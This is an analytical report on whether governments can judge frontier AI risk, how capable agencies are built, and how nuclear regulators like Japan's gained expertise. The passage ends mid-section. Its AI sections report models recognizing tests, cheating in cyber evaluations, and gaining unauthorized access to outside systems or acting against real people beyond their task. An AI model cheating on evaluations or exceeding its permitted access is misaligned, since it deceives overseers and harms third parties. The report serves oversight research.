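An institute that relies on a partner must be able to notice when the partner is wrong. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the British institute misses one dangerous model in ten. If Australian staff only read its reports, Australia misses that model too. If they also run their own tests and catch half of what the British miss, the combined miss rate falls to one in twenty. The Australian tests help only if they are different enough from the British ones to fail in different cases.

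The staff could show this skill without anyone's permission by rerunning some of the partner's tests on open models and publishing any results that differ. An auditor could also insert an error into a partner's report and see whether the staff notice it.

A specialized institute's findings should also change what people do in other countries. If Singapore's testers find that a safeguard fails in Malay, the developer should repair it, or the British institute should add Malay to its own tests. If the findings never have such effects, the institute may just have chosen a subject in which nobody will check its work.

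Finally, relying on a partner has to work quickly enough for someone in the institute's own country to act. An institute could record when a partner warned it of a danger, when it told the responsible regulator and what the regulator did. It could also name a second source for each kind of test, in case the first loses access. The agreement between Australia and Canada is an early chance to look for such preparations, because it calls for a joint work plan within 180 days of taking effect. A useful plan would set out who will test what, and what each country will do if the other can't do its tests.

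## Can any government body yet judge how dangerous a frontier model is?

Government testers can sometimes prove that a frontier model is dangerous, but nobody can yet prove that one is safe. More staff and money would help only up to a point, because there is no reliable method for finding the upper limit of what a model can do.

Even a body full of experts could therefore end up practicing compliance theater. Suppose a minister wants to know whether a model is safe before its release on Friday. The testers can't answer that, but they can report that the model failed all 40 hacking tasks they gave it. The minister's office shortens this to "passed its safety tests", and the next year the testers put the phrase in their own report template. The tests were real and nobody lied, but the public now believes the model is safe, which the tests couldn't establish.

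### What the experts concede

The second *International AI Safety Report*, published in February 2026 with contributions from more than 100 experts, found that reliable testing before release had become harder (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026). Models were more often able to tell a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in tests, so testers could miss dangerous capabilities. The report also described an "evidence dilemma", in which a government that acts too early may lock in measures that don't work, while one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

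The directors of the British institute were blunter, writing to Burnham in November that they saw no reliable evidence that today's safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. They added that AI companies increasingly use AI to build their next models. According to The Straits Times, they thought this had brought "recursive" self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human involvement, much closer in recent months.

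Safeguards, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests, are different from tests of whether a model is dangerous. But testers can't judge how dangerous a stronger model will be unless they can predict how well its safeguards will work.

The letter reflects well on the institute, since a body that only imitated oversight would have little reason to tell the prime minister that its field's methods may not be good enough. The institute would find it harder to write the same thing about a named model a week before its release, when a company and several ministers were waiting for a clear answer.

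### Why a failed attempt proves so little

Testers see only what a model did on the tries they gave it. Suppose a model can break into a certain type of network, but succeeds on only one try in 50. If the testers give it 20 independent tries, the probability that it fails every time is

0.98²⁰ = 0.67

An attacker who makes 100 tries would get in at least once with a probability of

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ = 0.87

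So the testers would probably see nothing, and the attacker would probably succeed.

More realistic tests reveal more but are riskier to run. For one cyber evaluation, Britain's AI Security Institute gave AI agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. In a few runs, the agents took sustained action against real people, which was outside their task. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AI Security Institute, 2026) describes how the institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after reporting the incident in August. It tightened the controls on internet access, began monitoring evaluations live and changed how it designs them. By 1 October it could resume most of its evaluation work.

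This is better evidence that the institute learns from its mistakes than anything in its 2025 review. It also means that any model released during the pause went without the most demanding cyber tests, at least at first.

Models can also behave differently because they are being tested. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five models the British institute tested for cheating in cyber evaluations tried to cheat. In March, the Berkeley nonprofit METR (2026), which tests frontier models, reviewed Anthropic's assessment of whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work. METR's main disagreement was that the model's awareness of being tested may have weakened the results. Anthropic acknowledges this problem in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, which lists as a limitation that such awareness may be more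 common than the company believes.

A model may learn to recognize tests without anyone intending it, unlike Volkswagen's cars, which were programmed to do so. Testing a model under everyday conditions is also harder than testing a car that way, because an unreleased model has few ordinary users, and most of them work for its developer.

### Results that expire within months

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which is roughly the length of task, judged by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. In January 2026, one of the main authors of this research wrote for METR (2026) that time horizons had grown about sixfold in nine months. The same author warned that many people overstate how precise the measurements are. If the growth was steady, the doubling time was

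9 ÷ log₂ 6 ≈ 3.5 months

If an agency needs seven months to build a new test and the trend continues, models' time horizons will quadruple by the time the test is ready.

According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's best task-based evaluations had saturated by the summer, meaning that models scored too high for the tests to measure the differences between them. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the skills models need for AI research were getting harder to measure as those skills improved.

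Reviews also go out of date. Anthropic's August report covered the models it had on 15 July. METR published its review of the report's misalignment chapter on 20 October, 14 weeks after that cutoff. At the earlier rate of growth, time horizons would have nearly doubled in those weeks.

### The developer keeps the records

Outside testers usually have to ask the company for the most useful evidence, and there can be a lot of it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company scanned about 141,000 transcripts of its models' work and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cyber evaluations. The scan missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident. Staff noticed the omission in August while gathering material for METR.

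Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An automated first stage flagged 9.2 million, Claude reviewed those, and the search found no other incidents as severe. A person who spent one minute on each flagged transcript would need about 85 working years. A government body would therefore need AI to do most of the reading, and would have to decide whether to trust the developer's own model to do it.

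But the fourth incident also shows that an outsider can help just by asking for records, because Anthropic found its mistake before METR had read anything. A developer may hold the best information without having examined it. Anthropic's August report also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier relevant to chemical and biological risks.

Brief access makes all this harder. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four developers gave the nonprofit access to their most capable internal models, the models' raw written reasoning, and private information about how the companies monitored them. This was much deeper access than a customer gets, but METR had only about a month to assess all four companies.

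METR later spent much longer at Anthropic, studying whether AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked there for eleven weeks, or roughly 27 person-weeks, and held about 15 interviews. An American agency with 30 days under Trump's executive order could match that staff time by assigning six or seven people to this one question, but it would have less time to wait for documents and ask follow-up questions.

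Even after eleven weeks, METR could only estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and it wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or three times. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that much of the private evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain too.

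### What skilled outsiders could conclude

METR's October review of the August report is a useful benchmark for government bodies. It concerned misalignment in high-stakes settings, here meaning the risk that a model with access to an organization's systems will harmfully tamper with those systems or with the organization's decisions. Anthropic had raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low".

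Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and called the review "relatively lightweight". For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), reviewers also interviewed staff. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the 2026 review but did neither.

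The reviewers' best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July. They put this down mainly to the models' limited capabilities, rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or the training meant to make its models behave as intended. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that a higher risk would have shown up. If July's models were safe mainly because they were weak, the judgment may not hold for more capable successors.

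The public version of Anthropic's report left out examples that made the reviewers think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful outsider who read only that version would have had too much confidence in the monitoring.

METR found a similar problem in the chapter on AI that automates research. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from July's models was low, but judged it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

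*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of what Anthropic wrote about how much AI was speeding up its research. The public version said the speedup had not yet reached a factor of two, while the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called a factor above two plausible. In METR's wider study of the speedup, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the reviewers had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. That reason is legitimate, but the redactions leave the public dependent on METR's account of the evidence.

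An earlier METR review is a good example of how to report a weak case. In May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but found that the company's evidence didn't establish this. METR would probably have disagreed without other evidence, including its own tests. It also noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a no.

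Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants. The following month, Anthropic gave six METR staff nearly the same access as its own risk team and had no veto over the publication of their risk analysis, according to 春夏冬 (2026) in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*. This answers part of the criticism, but the access still depends on Anthropic's consent.

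A government body with legal powers wouldn't depend on that consent, and it might know more than METR about weapons or cyberattacks. But it would face the same ambiguous evidence about misalignment. If it saw less evidence than METR but reported more confidence, outsiders should ask what that confidence was based on.

### Caution without certainty

Regulators of other dangerous technologies also started with poor science. To be useful, a government body needs to know only whether a model is dangerous enough to justify a particular precaution, not exactly how dangerous it is.

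Suppose, with invented numbers, that delaying a model by a month would cost £100 million. The model might cause £10 billion in damage, and a month of extra work on its safeguards would halve the probability of that, *p*. The delay is worth its cost if

½ × *p* × £10 billion > £100 million

which is true when *p* is above 2 percent. A body that can only place *p* between 3 and 30 percent knows very little about the model, but it knows enough to recommend the delay. If its range runs from 0.1 to 30 percent, this calculation won't settle the matter, and someone has to decide how much risk the public should bear.

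Some developers already act on uncertain results. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 after their tests couldn't rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. A regulator could require less willing companies to do the same, without first proving that a model is dangerous.

This approach works best when the precaution is minor compared with the possible harm and easy to reverse, such as a smaller first release or tighter limits on internet access. It also requires the authority to impose the precaution, which the EU AI Office has and the British institute lacks.

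The speed of AI progress weakens the case. An aircraft type stays in service for decades, so a regulator can apply the lessons of a crash to thousands of similar aircraft, but an AI developer may replace a model before testers finish studying its failure. Some lessons, such as how to secure a test environment, will carry over to the next model, but an estimate of what the old model can do may not.

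Companies also use their newest models internally before releasing them, so delaying a release does not stop a model from helping to build its successor. This use of models led the British directors to think that self-improvement had come closer. To require caution at that stage, a regulator would need authority over development, and it is unclear how far even the EU's powers cover unreleased models.

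Finally, caution can become routine. If testers can never rule out serious danger, they will give every new model the same warning and recommend the same one-month delay. Developers will plan for the delay, and ministers will stop reading the warnings. To prevent this, testers would have to state beforehand which results would shorten the delay and which would extend it. They could then learn something from each model, even if they were never certain how dangerous it was.

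## Which ways of building capable government agencies have worked?

Hiring people on merit and offering them a career has more research behind it than any other approach, although most of that research compares places that also differ in many other ways. The evidence on higher pay is stronger because it comes from randomized experiments, but it supports only the narrower claim that better pay attracts better applicants. Researchers have relied mainly on correlations and case studies to evaluate three other approaches: giving officials more discretion, letting them solve local problems by trial and error, and building a few strong agencies inside a weak state.

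### Hiring on merit

The German sociologist Max Weber argued a century ago that a state works better if it recruits officials on merit and gives them predictable, rewarding careers. Evans and Rauch (1999), in *Bureaucracy and Growth*, tested this on 35 developing countries. They asked 126 experts to name the four agencies with the most power over a country's economic policy and to answer factual questions about them, such as how many senior officials had entered by examination and how long they usually stayed. Because the experts did not rate how good the agencies were, they had less opportunity to overrate those in countries that had grown rich.

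The answers to ten questions formed a scale on which Kenya scored 1 and Singapore 13.5. Scores correlated at 0.67 with economic growth per person from 1970 to 1990. After allowing for each country's income and schooling in 1965, each extra point went with 16 percentage points more growth over the 20 years. For a country that would otherwise have grown by 50 percent, that would mean growing about 2.6 percent a year instead of 2.0. A country's initial income had almost no correlation with its score, so poverty doesn't seem to rule out a merit-based bureaucracy.

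Much of the pattern comes from Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan, which had high scores and exceptional growth. When Evans and Rauch allowed for anything else these four had in common, the estimated effect shrank by 60 percent. It was no longer statistically significant once they also did the same for Latin America or sub-Saharan Africa. Pakistan had the same score as Hong Kong, but its economy grew far more slowly. Political scientists later used data going back as far as 1789 to compare countries with their own past, and concluded that the earlier comparisons had vastly overstated the link. They weren't sure that merit-based bureaucracy had any effect on growth.

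Economic growth is an indirect measure of how well officials do their jobs. A companion paper, *Bureaucratic Structure and Bureaucratic Performance in Less Developed Countries* (Rauch and Evans, 1999), used ratings of corruption and red tape produced by firms that advise foreign investors. Merit recruitment had the strongest relationship with good ratings, followed by career stability and promotion from within. The paper couldn't establish that competitive salaries mattered.

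Rauch and Evans also point out that a weak government may have nobody able to judge an official's work, but almost anyone can check whether the official passed an examination. Promotion from within is nearly as easy to check. Officials who expect to work together for decades also have reason to care what their colleagues think of them, which may discourage corruption without much supervision.

Oliveira, Abner and colleagues (2023), in *What does the evidence tell us about merit principles and government performance?*, reviewed 96 studies and found that most linked merit principles to better government performance. For example, all five studies of merit recruitment and corruption found less corruption where recruitment was on merit. But three of the four studies of job security and corruption found no significant relationship. The review is broad but not very strong evidence of cause and effect,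 because 48 percent of the studies looked at a single period, only 5 percent were experiments, and the review gave every method equal weight.

Merit hiring may also improve an office's management before it improves the service the office provides. *Merit-based Selection of Public Managers* (2016), an exploratory study of eight cases in Chile and Peru, found larger improvements in organizations' internal management than in their results. This is plausible because a manager hired on merit often inherits the same staff and budget that any other manager would.

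### Paying more

A government can assign salaries at random, which it can't easily do with civil service traditions. In 2011 Mexico wanted to hire 350 community development agents for poor and violent areas where local government had failed. Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi (2013), in *Strengthening State Capabilities*, studied the recruitment drive, which randomly assigned the salary advertised at each site. Sixty-five sites offered 5,000 pesos a month and the other 41 offered 3,750.

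All the applicants took a three-hour examination. J-PAL's *The Role of Financial Incentives in Recruiting Public Sector Employees* reports that those from the high-wage sites scored 0.19 standard deviations higher on an IQ test, which would put the average high-wage applicant above about 58 percent of the low-wage ones. They had also earned 22 percent more in their previous jobs. They scored slightly higher on a test of how much they cared about public service as well, although higher pay might be expected to attract people who care less about it.

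Higher pay also made hiring easier. About 43 percent of people accepted a job offer at the lower wage and 58 percent at the higher one. The difference was largest for unattractive posts. At the lower wage, people were less likely to accept jobs farther from home, but distance hardly mattered at the higher wage.

The Mexican study ended at recruitment, so it can't show whether the better applicants did better work. An experiment in Indonesia measured results, but only for existing teachers. The government was doubling the base pay of qualified teachers in stages over ten years. In *Double for nothing?*, De Ree, Muralidharan and colleagues (2018) arranged for eligible teachers in 120 randomly chosen schools to get earlier access to the raise, and compared these schools with 240 others.

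The teachers were happier with their income and reported less financial stress. After two years they were also less likely to have a second job. But their students learned no more than students in the other schools after two or three years, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out even a small gain. The raise was supposed to reward teachers for improving their skills and earning a certificate, but in practice the certification program mainly just raised their pay.

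The two experiments are compatible, because higher pay in Mexico changed who applied, while in Indonesia the same teachers kept teaching the same classes. The Indonesian raise might still attract better teachers, but only slowly. Suppose an agency replaces four of its 100 staff each year. If it raises everyone's pay, 96 of the 100 raises in the first year go to existing staff, and after ten years only about a third of the staff will have joined since the raise. De Ree and colleagues conclude that general raises are a very inefficient way to improve education if their only benefit is better recruits.

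### Giving officials more discretion

Once an agency has hired capable people, its managers have to decide how closely to supervise them. Rasul and Rogger (2018), in *Management of Bureaucrats and Public Service Delivery*, studied this in the Nigerian civil service, using independent engineers' assessments of 4,700 public projects and a survey of how the organizations responsible managed their staff. Completion rates were about 18 percent higher where officials had one standard deviation more autonomy, and about 14 percent lower where they faced one standard deviation more monitoring and incentives.

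The engineers' assessments are a strength of this study because officials could not inflate their own results. The direction of causation is less certain, because managers might trust staff who already finish their projects and watch the others more closely. That would produce the same correlations even if supervision did no harm.

Foreign aid offers a similar comparison, since staff in the field often know things that headquarters doesn't. In *When Reporting Undermines Performance*, Honig used evaluations of more than 14,000 projects by nine aid organizations to examine the trade-off between letting field staff use their judgment and making them answer to politicians at home. According to the Center for Global Development, he measured each organization's autonomy with surveys and each country's unpredictability with an index of state fragility. Greater autonomy was associated with better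 results, particularly in unpredictable countries.

Honig blames frequent reporting, which draws effort toward whatever leaves a record, an effect Michael Power also described in audits. Scholars Strategy Network's *How Frequent Reporting of Quantitative Accountability Measures Can Undermine Bureaucratic Performance* gives the example of training programs, where staff who must keep reporting attendance have a reason to fill the room even with people who will never use the skills.

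One weakness, which Honig (2014) acknowledges in *Navigation by Judgment*, is that the organizations evaluated their own projects. Uniform leniency would not matter much, but if the more autonomous organizations were especially lenient about their work in fragile states, autonomy would look more useful than it was.

An experiment in Pakistan provides better evidence that autonomy itself can help. For *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations*, Bandiera, Best and colleagues (2021) worked with the government of Punjab to give some purchasing officers more power to buy supplies without approval. These officers paid about 9 percent less for goods of the same quality. Autonomy helped more where the official who approved purchases tended to delay them until the end of the financial year.

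### Starting from a local problem

Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews described how organizations get stuck in capability traps, and they also proposed a way out. Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock (2012), in *Escaping Capability Traps Through Problem Driven Iterative Adaptation (PDIA)*, recommend starting with a problem that people in the government already want to solve, instead of a design that worked somewhere else. In outline, the procedure is:

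1. Choose a problem that matters to the officials involved and to someone with the power to support them.
2. Break it down by asking repeatedly why it happens, until some of the causes are small enough to work on.
3. Try something on one of those causes, with permission to depart from usual practice.
4. Review the result within weeks and use it to decide what to try next.
5. Bring in more people along the way, especially those who will have to carry out the change or could block it.

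Conventional reform projects are often evaluated only after the money has been spent. Under PDIA, officials are supposed to discover that an idea is bad while they can still drop it.

Sri Lanka tried the method in 2016. The Sri Lanka Export Development Board's *Targeting Sectors for FDI Attraction & Export Promotion* identifies the problem as too little foreign investment. That was too large for a small group of officials to solve, so a team worked on one part of it, how to choose which industries the country should try to attract. The officials came mainly from the two agencies that promote investment and exports, and facilitators from Harvard worked with them in cycles of about two weeks.

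The team scored industries on several criteria, including how many jobs they would create and how many of those would go to women. Officials then considered what the top-scoring industries would need, such as infrastructure and know-how, and how much of it Sri Lanka already had. According to the Harvard Growth Lab's *Re-visiting the “Sector Targeting” study*, they chose six sectors, divided into 16 subsectors, and worked out how to promote each one.

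*Learning to Target for Economic Diversification* (Andrews, Ariyasinghe and colleagues, 2017) presents this as evidence that a committed team with real support from above can fairly quickly develop a reliable way of choosing industries. The paper's 23 authors include the facilitators and the officials who took part. They knew the details best, but they also had reasons to see the work as a success.

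The list of sectors shows that the team completed a difficult task, but not how much the officials had learned. A better test would be whether they could later do a similar analysis without Harvard's help. Investment figures wouldn't settle the question, because even a very good list might have attracted few investors while Sri Lanka went through terrorist attacks in 2019, then the pandemic, and then a default on its foreign debt in 2022.

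The wider evidence for PDIA has the same limits. Most of it is case studies, many of them by people who developed or taught the method. There seems to be no randomized trial comparing PDIA teams with similar teams using another method. Governments that volunteer for PDIA may also be unusually willing to change.

The Accountability Initiative, an Indian research group, argues that the way India makes policy would limit PDIA's success there. Junior officials would need more say in decisions, and the government would have to change how it treats people whose experiments fail. This is a serious problem because an organization in a capability trap is likely to punish such failures. PDIA may therefore work best in places that already have some of the openness it is meant to create. Its supporters could reply that a small team needs only one senior protector to start, and can win over others with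 early results.

### Strong agencies in weak states

Some public agencies work well even though most others in the same state do not, and without any general reform of government. Researchers call them pockets of effectiveness. They are useful to study because they share a country, laws and political leaders with the weaker agencies around them, so none of these can explain the difference in performance.

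In *Patchwork Leviathan* (2020), the sociologist Erin Metz McDonnell compared several capable government units in Ghana, including some in the central bank and the finance ministry, with cases from Nigeria, Kenya, Brazil and China. She argues that a weak state usually has some skilled and conscientious officials but scatters them. A diligent official whose colleagues all leave at noon will probably give up or go elsewhere. If the same state puts 20 such people in one small unit, they can set the standard for each other.

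The successful units in Ghana had unusual control over whom they hired. They looked for people who had already shown they would work hard, often in demanding schools or jobs, and who understood how things got done in Ghana. New recruits then learned from their colleagues that punctuality and careful work were normal. Members came to want to protect the group's reputation, which also made the unit more attractive to people like them.

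These units still depended on the rest of the government for money, information and signatures. Their leaders had to shield the staff from political demands and find ways around slower offices. In most cases, they could do this only because someone powerful wanted the unit to succeed.

*Pockets of Effectiveness and the Politics of State-Building and Development in Africa* (2023), edited by Sam Hickey, examines those powerful people by comparing finance ministries, central banks, tax authorities and other agencies in Ghana, Kenya, Rwanda, Uganda and Zambia. Presidents tended to protect such an agency when they needed it to stay in power. Rulers can stay in power for decades with poor schools, but they may not last long if they can't collect taxes or control inflation.

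In the 1990s, Ugandan President Yoweri Museveni backed the finance ministry's senior official, Emmanuel Tumusiime-Mutebile, in imposing strict limits on spending, and inflation came down. Later, as elections became more competitive, Museveni wanted more money to spend on political support, and the ministry found it harder to refuse. The Uganda Revenue Authority had a similar early success before its revenue stalled.

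Such agencies can decline when their political sponsor leaves, because a new leader may see the staff as a rival's appointees or want the jobs for supporters. They can also decline when the sponsor's interests change, as the ministry did while Museveni was still in office.

This research also has a selection problem. Scholars pick agencies that succeeded and ask what they had in common. They seldom study units that had a powerful sponsor, good recruits and control over hiring but still accomplished little, so nobody knows how often that combination fails.

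### What recurs, and what conflicts

Selecting the right people is important in most of this research. Merit systems select by examination, higher wages gave Mexico's recruiters better applicants, and the Ghanaian units chose people who already had good work habits. The raise in Indonesia didn't change who was teaching, and student learning didn't improve.

Colleagues seem to matter as well. Rauch and Evans expected long careers to create shared standards among officials, and McDonnell described this happening in small units. The two accounts differ on how much of the government has to change. Evans and Rauch thought a merit-based core of economic agencies might be enough for growth, while McDonnell's units were often smaller than a single ministry. A small unit is easier to build, but it may take good people from offices that need them just as much. Research that measures only the unit's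 performance will miss the harm to those offices.

The findings on autonomy and accountability conflict more directly. In Nigeria, closer monitoring was associated with fewer completed projects, but in an Indonesian experiment it reduced theft. Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, studied more than 600 villages building roads with public money. When officials told a village that government auditors would definitely check its project, the share of spending that went missing fell by about eight percentage points.

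Part of the explanation is probably what the monitor can check. An engineer can dig up a piece of road and estimate what the materials cost, but checking whether a training course has made a ministry better at planning is much harder. Close monitoring should therefore do the most good where someone can inspect the final result, and the most harm where they can see only the paperwork. The Nigerian projects don't fit this neatly, since engineers could inspect many of them too. The harm there may have come from how managers monitored staff, or from the managers' tendency to watch the worst performers.

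Who holds officials to account also matters. In *When Does Transparency Improve Institutional Performance?*, Honig, Lall and Parks studied about 20,000 aid projects by 12 donor agencies in 183 countries. Many of the agencies had adopted policies that let the public request information. Projects did better under these policies if people whose requests were refused could appeal to an independent body, but not if the agency had the last word. An agency can thus give its staff considerable freedom in their daily work and still answer to outsiders for the results.

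The risk of giving officials more autonomy also depends on how they were hired. An official who got the job as a political favor could use the extra discretion to reward friends, while one chosen for careful work might use it to finish a project sooner. This suggests that a government should improve its hiring before it loosens supervision, but none of these studies tested that order.

The same uncertainty applies to making a good agency last. A powerful sponsor can protect an agency within months but can withdraw that protection just as fast. Examinations and career rules are harder for one politician to undo, though they take years to produce a generation of senior officials. An agency could use a sponsor's protection to establish such rules before the sponsor loses interest. The case studies make this look sensible, but there is no good estimate of how often it works.

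## How did regulators of other complex technologies build expertise?

Regulators of nuclear reactors and medicines have long had to judge products that the makers understand better than the regulators do. Japan set up a new nuclear regulator after the Fukushima disaster, ten African countries have brought their medicines regulators up to an international standard, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) became the world's most influential drug regulator over several decades. In each case, outsiders could check at least some of the regulators' expertise. Much of it was real, but developing specialists took far longer than passing laws and setting up offices. Japan's regulator still accepted falsified earthquake data 11 years after it opened.

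### Japan before and after Fukushima

In March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns in three reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi plant. The agency responsible for nuclear safety belonged to the economy ministry, which also promoted nuclear power. The agency's officials changed posts every few years, as Japanese civil servants usually do, so few of them became specialists.

Japan's parliament appointed an independent commission, which concluded in July 2012 that the Fukushima disaster was man-made and blamed regulatory capture. Regulators and the plant's owner, TEPCO, had known since 2006 that a tsunami could reach the site and cut off all its electricity. TEPCO did not fix the problem, and the regulators did not require it to. Another official body had once considered requiring plants to prepare for a long power failure, but it asked the operators to explain in writing why this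 was unnecessary.

A later inquiry, International House of Japan's *10-year Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident*, describes "homework style" regulation, in which the regulator sets tasks, the operator completes them, and passing counts as proof of safety. An operator can therefore pass even when the tasks address the wrong hazards. The inquiry contrasts this approach with American rules that set an objective, such as protecting residents in an accident, and let the operator choose the method.

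Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority opened in September 2012 as an independent commission. Under a "no-return rule", its staff were not supposed to go back to ministries that promote nuclear power. According to The Japan Times' *NRA adds 384 staff from defunct agency* (2014), the authority absorbed 384 people from a separate technical support organization in March 2014, which brought its staff to about 1,000. So until then, more than a third of the enlarged authority's staff, including many of its engineers, had worked for a different organization from the officials who made the decisions.

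The UN-linked International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends teams of foreign experts to review national regulators. In 2016, an IAEA team found that Japan's new nuclear authority was independent and transparent but needed more technical competence. The authority's inspectors also were not free to enter every part of a plant at any time. Claims Journal's *More Room for Improvement in Japan Nuclear Safety* (2016) reports that an earlier team had raised the inspection problem in 2007 and Japan had never acted on it.

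Parliament then changed the law. According to World Nuclear News' *IAEA notes strengthened safety inspections in Japan*, a follow-up team found that inspections had become stronger, and the new system took full effect in April 2020. Inspectors gained a working right of access 13 years after the first warning, and only after a disaster.

The authority has also shown it can refuse an operator. In 2021 it halted its review of a reactor at Tsuruga because the owner had altered geological data to make a fault under the site look less active, according to Japan Today's *Watchdog halts Tsuruga nuclear safety assessment after data tampering* (2021). In 2024 it rejected the reactor, the first rejection under the post-Fukushima rules. The old agency had no comparable record of opposing operators.

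### The earthquake data at Hamaoka

Chubu Electric, Japan's third-largest utility, wanted to restart two reactors at its Hamaoka plant, in an area where seismologists expect a huge earthquake. To pass the review, it had to estimate the strongest shaking that could occur there. The company told the regulator that it had generated 20 sets of seismic waves and selected the one closest to the average. According to Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026), employees had actually chosen the "representative" wave first, then picked 19 others that made it look average. Nuclear Engineering International reports that a contractor selected favorable data from more than 1,000 candidates, and in some cases from nearly 30,000.

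An example with invented numbers shows why the trick was hard to see. Suppose simulated earthquakes average 100 on some scale of shaking, with half of them above that level. An engineer who wants a lower figure picks one that scores 80 and adds 19 others that score between 70 and 90. The file the reviewer receives is consistent, because its 20 waves average about 80 and the representative wave is close to that average.

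The reviewer could still catch the engineer by simulating another 20 waves independently, since they would probably average about 100. The probability that 20 honestly chosen waves would all score below 100 is

0.5²⁰ ≈ 1 in 1 million

The authority broadly approved Chubu Electric's estimate in 2023. It learned of the fraud in February 2025 from a whistleblower who used a channel provided by the nuclear law, according to *Chubu Electric's Data Cherry-Picking Discovered via Whistleblowing*. It began questioning the company that May. *Chubu Electric Suspected of N-Plant Data Fraud Cover-Up* (Adnkronos, 2026) reports that the company then collected and rewrote data after the fact, affecting 69 of the 225 sets under investigation.

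In September 2026, a committee of outside lawyers found improper practices in at least 208 of the 225 assessments. It could not judge the other 17 because the records were incomplete (张 (2026), in *日本一核电站抗震数据造假被定为“最严重”级别*). The authority's staff gave the violation the most serious of four ratings, and observers expect a penalty by the end of the year. The company's president and chair resigned, and the company withdrew its application to restart the reactors (Yamaguchi (2026), in *Japanese utility execs resign over falsified quake safety data for 2 nuclear reactors*).

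The authority had independence, legal powers and hundreds of technical staff, but it failed to find what an operator had hidden. It depended on the company's own account of what it had done, as the American aviation regulator did with Boeing's flight software. At Tsuruga, reviewers could detect changed wording by comparing new documents with older ones, but this could not work at Hamaoka because the revealing data had never been in the file.

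In May 2026, four months before the lawyers' report, an environmental group had criticized this dependence. Its slides, *劣化する原子力規制* (満田, 2026), complained that the authority's reviews start from operators' own evaluations. At the Takahama plant, reviewers reportedly did not check the original data from metal samples that show how a reactor vessel is aging. The group opposes nuclear power, but the Hamaoka case supports its point. The authority deserves some credit for having a channel that a whistleblower trusted. Both Hamaoka reactors had also been shut down since 2011, so neither was restarted on the basis of the false figures.

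### Specialists near retirement

Few young people are replacing the Nuclear Regulation Authority's experienced engineers. About half of its 1,064 staff are 50 or older, according to its chair, 山中 (2026), in *原子力規制における人材育成*. Among inspectors, 122 of 178 are 50 or older and only nine are under 30, according to the authority's draft personnel strategy from September, *原子力規制委員会人事戦略の策定* (2026). Reviewers are younger, with 78 of 203 aged 50 or older.

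The authority has tried to train its own experts. Since 2017, people in the most specialized posts have needed an in-house qualification, which they earn through classes, supervised work and an oral examination. New recruits visit Fukushima, and everyone spends two weeks at a regional inspection office in their second year. Technical staff on the standard career path spend at least six years in the first grade, seven in the second and ten in the third before becoming managers. Nobody has yet completed this 23-year path inside the authority, which is only 14 years old.

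Yamanaka (山中) explains that the nuclear authority has no reactor of its own, so its staff can't gain experience by running one. It therefore also needs people who learned the work elsewhere. But it hired only 36 experienced people as reviewers and inspectors from fiscal 2020 through 2026 (the last year is incomplete), compared with 73 in the previous seven years. Reviewing and inspection are the core of the authority's work, but only 16 percent of experienced applicants want those jobs.

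Hiring from industry brings back the risk of conflicts of interest. Some of the Nuclear Regulation Authority's staff are on loan from the companies it regulates or from their subcontractors, and a few of them work in its licensing departments. *The Nuclear Regulation Authority should implement strict regulations to ensure its independence* (2026), by the anti-nuclear group CNIC, acknowledges that their share is small and that the rules bar them from work involving their own employer, but objects that the arrangement still undermines the authority's independence. A complete ban on such staff would reduce the conflict of interest, but it would also remove some of the few people who know how a plant works.

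The no-return rule involves a similar trade-off, since it protects independence but makes it harder to exchange staff with other ministries. In 2026, another IAEA team advised the authority to draw up a long-term staffing plan and the government to make personnel rules more flexible. The draft strategy includes a promise to examine problems with the rule. The authority has requested 89.3 billion yen for fiscal 2027, up from 55.1 billion, according to its budget document, *令和９年度原子力規制委員会概算要求等概要*. Even if it gets the money, it can't hire many engineers with 15 years' experience of reviewing reactors, because very few exist outside its own staff.

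### Grading medicines regulators

Medicines regulators have an unusual advantage, because the World Health Organization (WHO) grades them against a common standard. A national regulator first grades itself. WHO then formally assesses it with experts from other countries, and the two agree on what the regulator should improve.

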